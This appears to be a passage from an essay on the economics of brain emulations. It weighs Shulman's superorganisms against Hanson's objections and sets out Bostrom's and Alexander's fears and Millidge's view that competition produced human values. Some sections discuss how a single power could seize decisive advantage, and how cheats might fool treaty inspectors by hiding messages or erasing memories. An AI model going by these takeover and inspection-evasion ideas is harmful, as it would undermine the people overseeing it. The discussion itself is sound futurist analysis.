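Competition might produce such members without a dictator. Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, because these groups could do more work with the same hardware. People work much better when they aren't tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save the lawyer's mind when she was working at her best, start a copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity several-fold on tasks that take less than an hour.

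An em who insists on continuing to run must pay for hardware while she rests as well as while she works, so superorganisms could charge less for the same work. Once competition had pushed the price of that work down to the superorganisms' costs, she would no longer earn enough to pay for her hardware.

Ordinary clans could also save much of the same money by using spurs. Shulman puts more weight on gains that build up through repeated experiments. A superorganism could teach tax law to a thousand copies of the lawyer, each in a different way, keep the copy who learned most, and delete the others to free hardware for the next round. If the methods' effects had a standard deviation of 5%, the best of a thousand would be about 16% better than the average. The group could also test changes to the emulation software, most of which would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Other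 clans couldn't use a method that worked only on the lawyer's brain, so her group's lead could keep growing.

Shared aims would also help the group profit from its discoveries, because its members would not make so many improved copies that their own wages fell. Other clans might have to rely on patents, which pirates would have an enormous incentive to infringe.

Enough people may already have attitudes that would let them accept deletion as ems. In a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, a little over a third of the philosophers polled accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Ordinary deletion is harder to accept, because the em's sibling copies live on but nobody continues from her last moment. Other ems might believe that deletion is death and still agree to it, as a soldier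 may die for her country. An em who cared only about her own future would also have a reason to encourage solidarity among her copies. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about herself.

Resetting copies would keep these loyalties stable. A superorganism could test one saved mind in thousands of staged situations, make as many copies as it needed, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its loyalties. Shulman noted that a government could use such copies to enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a dictatorship.

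### War, inspection and the path to one power

Willingness to lose members could also change the balance of power between states. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. If the attackers care about their individual survival, a 90% chance of death gives each of them a strong reason not to start the war. A superorganism would regard the loss as little worse than its daily deletions. With the economy doubling every month, a population cut to a tenth of its size could recover in 3.3 doublings, or about 100 days.

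Self-interested ems might be less cautious than the example implies, because they could have backups too. But with 90% of the hardware gone, most would have to wait for someone to build them a new computer, and they might not trust the survivors to do so. Copying also makes the victim harder to destroy. A power with backups in hundreds of hidden places might lose its cities and still recover, and the attacker would then have suffered terrible losses without winning. So the example is frightening mainly if hardware is easy to destroy and the losing side cannot rebuild before the winner takes its territory.

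Superorganisms might unite peacefully instead. Suppose two states want to stop each other from developing a dangerous technology, but neither will let foreign inspectors see its secrets. Shulman proposes joint teams containing copies from both sides. The team would run inside a program that everyone could examine, and all its members would see the same evidence. They could send out only short, public messages, to prevent them from smuggling out secrets in code. Any member could still warn the world about a violation without the others' agreement. Resetting the team afterwards would erase whatever else it had learned. If more superorganisms joined, the monitoring system could grow into a singleton.

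Each part of this arrangement depends on technology that a cheat might defeat. Programmers have already hidden traps in innocent-looking arms-control software, so letting everyone read the program is not enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that a leader could secretly order subordinates to break a treaty in secret and then erase her memory of the order, so that she would pass any lie detector. Regular interviews could make this harder, because inspectors might question her before she erased the memory. Digital weapons research might still leave few physical traces.

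Shulman thought a singleton might impose terrible values, but that without one, competition might force every group to adopt risky changes to its members' minds until nothing that people now value remained. Bostrom has wanted global coordination for similar reasons, including that it could prevent arms races and a race into space that would waste most of the resources there. Shulman concluded that people should choose and test the first ems for benevolence, because a singleton might later develop from them.

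### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a 2011 Overcoming Bias post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that beings with the same values can coordinate better, but doubted that the advantage was large enough, or easy enough to obtain, to unite a civilisation.

Hanson's evidence is that successful systems share values much more closely on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one animal's brain have more unified aims than a family or a species does, and a team or a firm is more united than a nation. Hanson thinks this is because parts of a large system have to adapt to different circumstances, and their values change along with everything else. Shulman, as Hanson reads him, assumes that a mind's values fit in a small file that every part of a large system can easily use. But if values are mixed up with skills and habits, a lawyer who spends ten years among bankers may come to care about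 different things while learning her job. Finding and correcting all these differences could take a lot of work.

Resetting the lawyer would avoid the problem, but she would also lose what she had learned. If one copy specialises in shipping contracts and another in divorce, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both sets of skills. A group that uses one version for every case will have to choose somebody who is good on average, and rivals with specialists will beat her at each task. Hanson expects a superorganism to lose much of its capacity for innovation this way. Selecting more strongly for loyalty might also make minds less agile, because genetic and cultural evolution have already been fitting human minds into loyal teams for a long time.

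Most of the gains that Shulman describes would not require shared values. For most of history, farmers who could not produce enough food faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often took their place. Property and trade produced that result among people who cared mainly about themselves. Ems could do better, because an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The lawyer might accept that her copy will start with enough money for a month and will end when the copy can no longer pay for hardware. She would have to accept such endings peacefully, but she would not need to be devoted to a group.

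A superorganism would need property rights anyway, to protect itself from theft or enslavement by other clans. Once courts existed for that purpose, using them for disputes within a clan would add little expense. Hanson concluded that copying might make organisations somewhat larger than they are today. He also expected copies of the same highly trained worker to find it a little easier to agree. He saw no reason why either effect would lead to one organisation running the world.

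His argument is strongest for ordinary business. If contracts can secure most of the savings from short-lived copies, firms have little reason to pay for perfect loyalty. The argument is weaker for war and treaties, because no court has authority over two sovereign powers that can destroy each other. The pattern of scale is also less conclusive than it looks, because every nation so far has had to work with people it could not copy, reset or inspect from the inside, and emulation would remove those limits. Copies would still diverge as they adapted to local conditions, though, and a group that completely stopped this adaptation would stop learning.

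### How a single power might form later

Bostrom takes a middle position in *Superintelligence*. He allows that several powers might survive the arrival of machine intelligence, but suggests that one of them could become dominant in a second technological transition, such as ems designing an AI that could improve itself.

The later change would happen in a much faster world, where a group of kilo-ems three days ahead of its rivals would lead by more than eight subjective years. If that group made the breakthrough and needed five subjective years, or less than two days, to turn it into a means of disabling everyone else, it would finish before its rivals reached the breakthrough. A spy who passed on the design within hours could remove most of that lead.

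Speed alone does not favour the leader, because defences would improve faster too. Bostrom argues that the new technology must advance quickly compared with the rest of the economy. The same breakthrough would therefore stand out less in an economy that was already growing quickly. If Hanson is right to expect AI to improve only a little faster than other technologies, a takeover of this kind would be unlikely.

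Bostrom also thinks the leader might be more willing to use an advantage in a second transition than in the first. It would have superhuman advisers to explain its options, and its members could have backups, which would make them less afraid of retaliation. Neither factor makes the leader more likely to gain that advantage.

He also broadens Shulman's idea of a superorganism. Its members must share a goal, but they need not descend from the same person. A clan could train one copy in accounting and another in engineering, and add people with other talents if it knew how to give them the same loyalty. Large organisations today waste effort on office politics and on supervising employees who have their own aims. If designers could remove those conflicts, the most efficient size for a firm or state might increase a great deal. Hanson's guess that no clan, firm, city or nation would hold more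 than a third of the total for its category rests on data from organisations that still have those conflicts.

Self-sacrifice is less of an advantage when ems can be deleted against their will, because any employer could then delete a redundant copy. A superorganism would still save the cost of forcing its copies to comply. If the law banned involuntary deletion, however, firms with self-interested workers would have to pay to keep obsolete copies running, while superorganisms would not, because their members would agree to be deleted. A law that protected ems could therefore help superorganisms grow faster.

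### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute concerns quantities that experiments on copies could measure:

| Question | Finding that would favour superorganisms | Finding that would favour Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Do copies keep the same values while learning different jobs? | Specialists remain loyal, or are cheap to check | Skills and values change together, and checks are expensive |
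| What does a reset cost? | A fresh copy can quickly learn what her predecessor discovered | Much of a worker's skill disappears with her |
| Do shared values add much to good contracts? | Loyal teams produce far more | Self-interested teams do nearly as well |
| Can rivals verify a treaty? | Joint teams detect hidden work | Cheats can hide it or deceive the inspectors |

The cost of checking specialists may be the most important of these. Suppose an em lawyer works 300 hours a month. If a fresh copy needs nine hours a month to check her loyalty, supervision adds 3% to the cost of labour. If the copy must work through everything she has read to understand her, the cost doubles. Even 3% could matter in a competitive trade, since Hanson estimates that the best worker in the world is only about 3% more productive than the second best. A dominant power could afford either cost, which is another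 reason values are easier to preserve after competition ends than during it.

Whether or not deletion is a kind of death, the growth of superorganisms depends on what ems believe about it and how they act. Researchers could find that out by asking the first few ems. They could study drift in values before ems exist, because AI models already start each job from the same saved file. A laboratory could train thousands of copies of one model in different trades, let them work for months, and test whether unspecialised copies could recognise the ones whose aims had changed. The results would apply most directly to AI workers, since nobody knows whether values and skills are as closely mixed in a trained model as they are in a human brain.

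## Whether competition would leave human-like workers in place

Competition could end an emulation economy without any conquest or treaty. As long as clans and firms compete, they will look for cheaper ways to get work done, and the cheapest worker may eventually have little in common with a human being. In that case, competition would continue after the ems had disappeared.

An em accountant who costs $1,000 a year to run might add up figures, read contracts, write reports, talk to clients and notice when something in the books looks wrong. After work, she might play chess with friends. Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution describes two ways competition might eliminate someone like her.

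### Outsourced minds and joyless ones

In one scenario, researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between them. An em accountant finds that renting an arithmetic module is cheaper than doing her own sums. Later she rents a language module to write her reports, and an executive module that scans her goals and manages her affairs. An em who insists on doing all this herself may enjoy it, but she is less efficient and gradually loses ground to ems who outsource.

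Eventually the economy may contain only modules and no whole people. Bostrom compares this to a world of corporations and states, which we usually assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. A network of modules could be far more intelligent than any human and still feel nothing, in which case wealth would keep growing but no one would enjoy it.

In the other scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but give up humour, friendship, art and games, because these no longer help them compete. They compete instead through "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

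Play might survive as a form of advertising. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to grow it, and an accountant's wit shows that she has a quick mind. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much play, because ems do not need to attract mates to reproduce and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays also have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth. Hanson likewise expects ems to show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would know one another better.

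Ems who kept their hobbies might survive indefinitely while owning an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom counts even that as a disaster, because the resources that went to their competitors could have supported better lives.

### When outsourcing pays

Both scenarios assume that human traits cost more than they earn and that no power stops ems from shedding them. The outsourcing scenario also assumes that minds can be divided into parts that their owners can trade.

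Bostrom concedes that minds may not divide well into separate modules. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive module. The most efficient worker would then still be a bundle of modules about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this, since the human brain evolved under limits that software does not have, such as being unable to copy a brain region at will or send rapid signals between two people's heads.

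He points to the economic literature on why firms exist, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase. Its reasoning suggests a simple test. If a task costs the accountant c to do herself, a module charges p for it, and explaining the task and checking the result cost t, she outsources when

p + t < c

Suppose arithmetic takes a fifth of her time, so that c is $200 a year. A module that rents for $20 and needs $30 worth of checking saves her $150. Writing reports takes $300 worth of her time. A language module rents for $50, but explaining every client's history to it costs $280, so she keeps writing the reports herself. If a common standard later cuts the cost of explaining to $100, she rents the module. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires t to fall for nearly every task, including those where most of the work is knowing the context.

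Handing over a task also doesn't remove the ability to do it. After renting the arithmetic module, the accountant still has the part of her brain that does sums, and still pays to run it. She can use the time she saves to see more clients, but her hardware costs fall only if someone can remove that part without damaging the rest.

Human traits may also be less of a competitive disadvantage than Bostrom fears if workers can put off enjoying them, like the clan that hoped to give up law for music one day. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman's blog, argues that a civilisation that wants happy lives would be almost exactly as competitive in a race to settle the stars as one that only wants to expand. Waiting helps the accountant much less, because her wage barely covers her hardware, leaving her unable to save for a later life of chess, and the competition for her job may never end.

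Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing crude, because outsourcing is often the best way to get something done. He would rather tax it and subsidise whole minds. He doubts that a free market would protect whole minds, even if everyone wanted them to exist in the distant future, because each person's contribution would make almost no difference and most would leave the expense to others. A single country that taxed outsourcing would fall behind its rivals, so he proposed a singleton.

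### Why Hanson expects minds to change slowly

*The Age of Em* assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks, because brains are complex and still poorly understood. Hanson noted in 1994 that evolution mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. Parts that evolved this way may depend on one another in ways nobody has mapped, so removing one could break several others.

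Hanson therefore expects ems to lose inclinations more readily than abilities. Their interest in art, sex or parenting might fade, but they would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He thinks the most entrenched features will last longest, namely those that support social interaction, embody shared standards, or are common to most mammals. A shared standard is hard for one em to change alone, just as a person gains little from improving a language's grammar if everyone else keeps speaking the old way.

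In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes a possible path in which developers would mainly look for modifications that made ems more productive in their existing jobs and relationships. Most of these modifications would be small, so minds, jobs and social arrangements would change together. As developers learned to separate parts of em brains, they would build some of those parts into ordinary robots, because the parts would fit easily into an economy designed around ems. These might include the parts that let an accountant spot a suspicious invoice. Hanson thinks the em era could plausibly end when such robots outperform ems at nearly all jobs.

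His 1994 essay had placed the end earlier, when cheap human-level AI arrived or when minds could be changed substantially, such as by splitting off "partials". In his later account, partial minds could be in use for a long time before the last ems lost their jobs.

Software could replace ems even if their complexity makes them hard to redesign. An accountant's client could buy the arithmetic, then the reports, and finally the advice from software that isn't based on a scanned brain, and the software's developers wouldn't need to understand the accountant's mind. AI models already do parts of such jobs. Hanson's argument therefore counts against Bostrom's picture of minds in pieces, but it gives little reason to think ems would keep their jobs.

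### How far a few tweaks could go

Scott Alexander thinks that even simple tweaks could make ems "effectively inhuman". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), his mostly admiring review of *The Age of Em*, compares many of these tweaks to psychiatric drugs. They would be stronger than real drugs, because an operator could target a single brain region and there would be no body to harm. Alexander expects employers to suppress sexual desire almost immediately, since a high dose of an antidepressant can already do that. A simulated stimulant could keep an em accountant focused on a ledger all day.

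He worries most about control of the brain's reward centre. An em who could switch on her own pleasure would have no use for leisure. If her employer controlled the switch, he could make her want only to finish her next task.

Alexander places such workers on a spectrum that ends in an "Ascended Economy", an idea he draws from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with software. Eventually, its shareholders are banks that exist only to grow, and its customers are other companies of the same kind. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between that economy and one full of heavily tweaked ems.

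Research on tweaks would be fast. Alexander points out that experimenters could run controlled trials on thousands of copies and reload any that came to harm. A trial that followed 1,000 kilo-ems for a subjective year would take less than nine hours of calendar time and cost about $1 million in hardware. The research could also be extremely profitable. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply imagines a tweak that lets an em do the same work with 10% less processing power, for which its inventors charge 5% of wages. If a million em accountants each earned $1,000 a year, the inventors would collect $50 million a year from them alone.

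To guard against tweaks that go too far, Bostrom suggested that an em could copy herself before making a change and authorise the copy to reverse it if the copy judged that she had become worse. But an employer who controlled her reward centre would have no reason to allow that.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Alexander had "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". He argued that our habits and brain modules exist because they once helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. Breaks make workers more productive, and this does not seem to depend much on motivation. Mind-wandering distracts workers from the task at hand but helps them find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues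 who build relationships, and love and sex can help with those. Hanson's best example was Alexander himself, who had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays. In an em economy, Hanson thought, there would be demand for many copies of him, "pretty much just as he is".

Tweaking a mind so that it never tires might raise output considerably. *The Age of Em* gives figures, which Slate Star Codex quotes, of about 0.1% lost performance for each minute of mental work and about 1% recovered for each minute of rest. At those rates, an accountant who works for an hour and then rests for six minutes produces about 12% less than one who never tires. But a spur who starts rested, works for an hour and then ends produces only about 3% less. Copying therefore achieves most of the gain without any change to the mind, at least in short tasks that teach the worker nothing worth remembering.

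Small tweaks could still add up. If a thousand tweaks each raised output by 0.1% and did not interfere with one another, together they would multiply it by about 2.7. If brains are as tangled as Hanson believes, many of the tweaks would interfere with one another. He limits his claim to the early em era and offers no "long term assurances". He has the better argument for that period, because the first tweaked ems would still need to get along with clients and colleagues who had ordinary human minds. Once most colleagues were also tweaked, friendliness and small talk might be worth much less.

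The two men also disagree about whether a life of work is a bad one. Hanson observes that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 discussion, lists reasons ems might or might not enjoy working all the time. Employers would probably select people who like work, and ems would be free of injury, but their happiness would last only if it kept helping them compete. Hanson agreed in the comments that an em's comfortable surroundings must not distract her from her work. The kind of work matters too. Ordinary software can most easily take over the repetitive drudgery in Bostrom's scenario, so the jobs left to conscious ems might be more varied.

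### Whether competition made us human

Bostrom and Alexander both treat competition as eroding human values. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition produced those values.

Millidge's first example is plankton, which compete about as hard as anything alive, yet no single best species has replaced the rest. A species that puts more energy into one ability has less for others, and its presence creates openings for new species. If a species becomes very common, its rivals gain more by evolving ways to beat it, so rarer species with other strategies do better. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

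Among social animals, competition also favors cooperation, because a group can defeat an individual. Affection holds groups together, so on this view the accountant's friendships are part of what made her ancestors successful. Anger and envy lead animals to punish cheats, and play and curiosity help them explore. Creatures that cannot calculate the consequences of every theft rely on rules such as "do not steal", which sum up what usually benefits them. Millidge expects that when competition relaxes, traits will drift randomly, which mostly makes creatures less fit and produces strange results that people would not value either.

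Millidge lists several conditions that must hold for such values to evolve. The agents must have roughly equal power and something to gain from trade. They must be able to communicate, remember who behaved badly, and have some opportunity to cheat. They must also lack the computing power to work out the best move in every case.

Whole ems would meet most of these conditions, since Hanson's leading clans would all know one another's reputations. Suppose an honest deal earns each of two clans 3, and a clan that cheats earns 5 once, after which both earn only 1 from every later deal. If the chance of another deal is always q, honesty pays when

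3 / (1 − q) ≥ 5 + q / (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is at least one half. Clans that expected to deal with each other again would have good reason to be honest. A spur who ends within the hour makes no later deals herself, but her cheating would hurt her clan in its later deals.

A buyer who can test an arithmetic module's answers or read its code does not need to trust it, so the module gains nothing from honesty or affection. Millidge recognises that perfect monitoring could make many human values unnecessary, and that minds able to merge might stop trading with one another. He imagines them forming super-minds, as single cells once formed animals. A liver cell can specialise because, unlike a bacterium, it does not have to do everything for itself. Millidge's scenario is close to Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, but described from the larger mind's point of view. Competition might reward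 honesty and restraint in the super-minds while their parts lost whatever made them resemble people.

In a further objection, one commenter on the published transcript distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from being friendly because it is useful, and argued that an agent that cooperates only because it is useful will betray its partners when that changes. Another pointed out that machines could have trust, reputation and coalitions that excluded humans, and might have no experiences at all. Millidge conceded that competition does not always produce goodness, but maintained that it can, and that it did in human evolution.

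This objection is weaker for ems than for other software. Ems would start with the attachments that humans evolved, and if Hanson is right about the brain's complexity, these would be hard to remove. A program designed from scratch might cooperate just as well without them.

### An accountant in pieces

Competition might change the accountant in the following order:

| Change | What is left of her |
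|---|---|
| She uses software for her sums | A whole mind, with more time for clients |
| Tweaks fix her attention on work, and her employer controls her reward centre | A whole brain with hardly any interests |
| She rents a language module split off from another em | A mind that relies on part of someone else's |
| An executive module chooses her jobs and manages her money | Her judgement about clients and fraud |
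| A firm keeps only the part of her that detects fraud | One module |
| Ordinary software does the whole job for less | Nothing |

An emulated accountant could use software for sums without ending the em economy, since human accountants have used it for decades. In Alexander's view, that economy would be over in every way that matters once her employer controlled her attention and rewards, even though her whole brain would still be running.

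Under Hanson's 1994 definition, the era would end when someone could split a working language module off from an em, because that module would be a partial mind. Under his 2016 account, the era would continue until robots did nearly every job better than ems, so losing one profession would not end it.

Bostrom was concerned with the loss of value and did not define an end to the em economy. He would regret even the tweaks, as a case of all work and no fun. His worse outcome, a society with nobody in it, would arrive only when every module that firms kept was unconscious, so it would not have arrived if the fraud detector still had feelings. Millidge's talk does not define an end either, but his conditions suggest that the executive module would be the turning point, because the accountant would then no longer decide whom to trust or need to earn trust herself.

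The changes could also come in a different order from the one in the table. Cheap AI might take over the accountant's whole job before anyone learned to separate her language from the rest of her mind. This now looks more likely, since AI models already write reports and check figures. If the same happened in every trade, the leading clans would lose the wages that had kept them dominant, however secure their position had been. The accountant would still have her whole mind and her love of chess, but she could keep running only if she had savings or someone else paid for her hardware.
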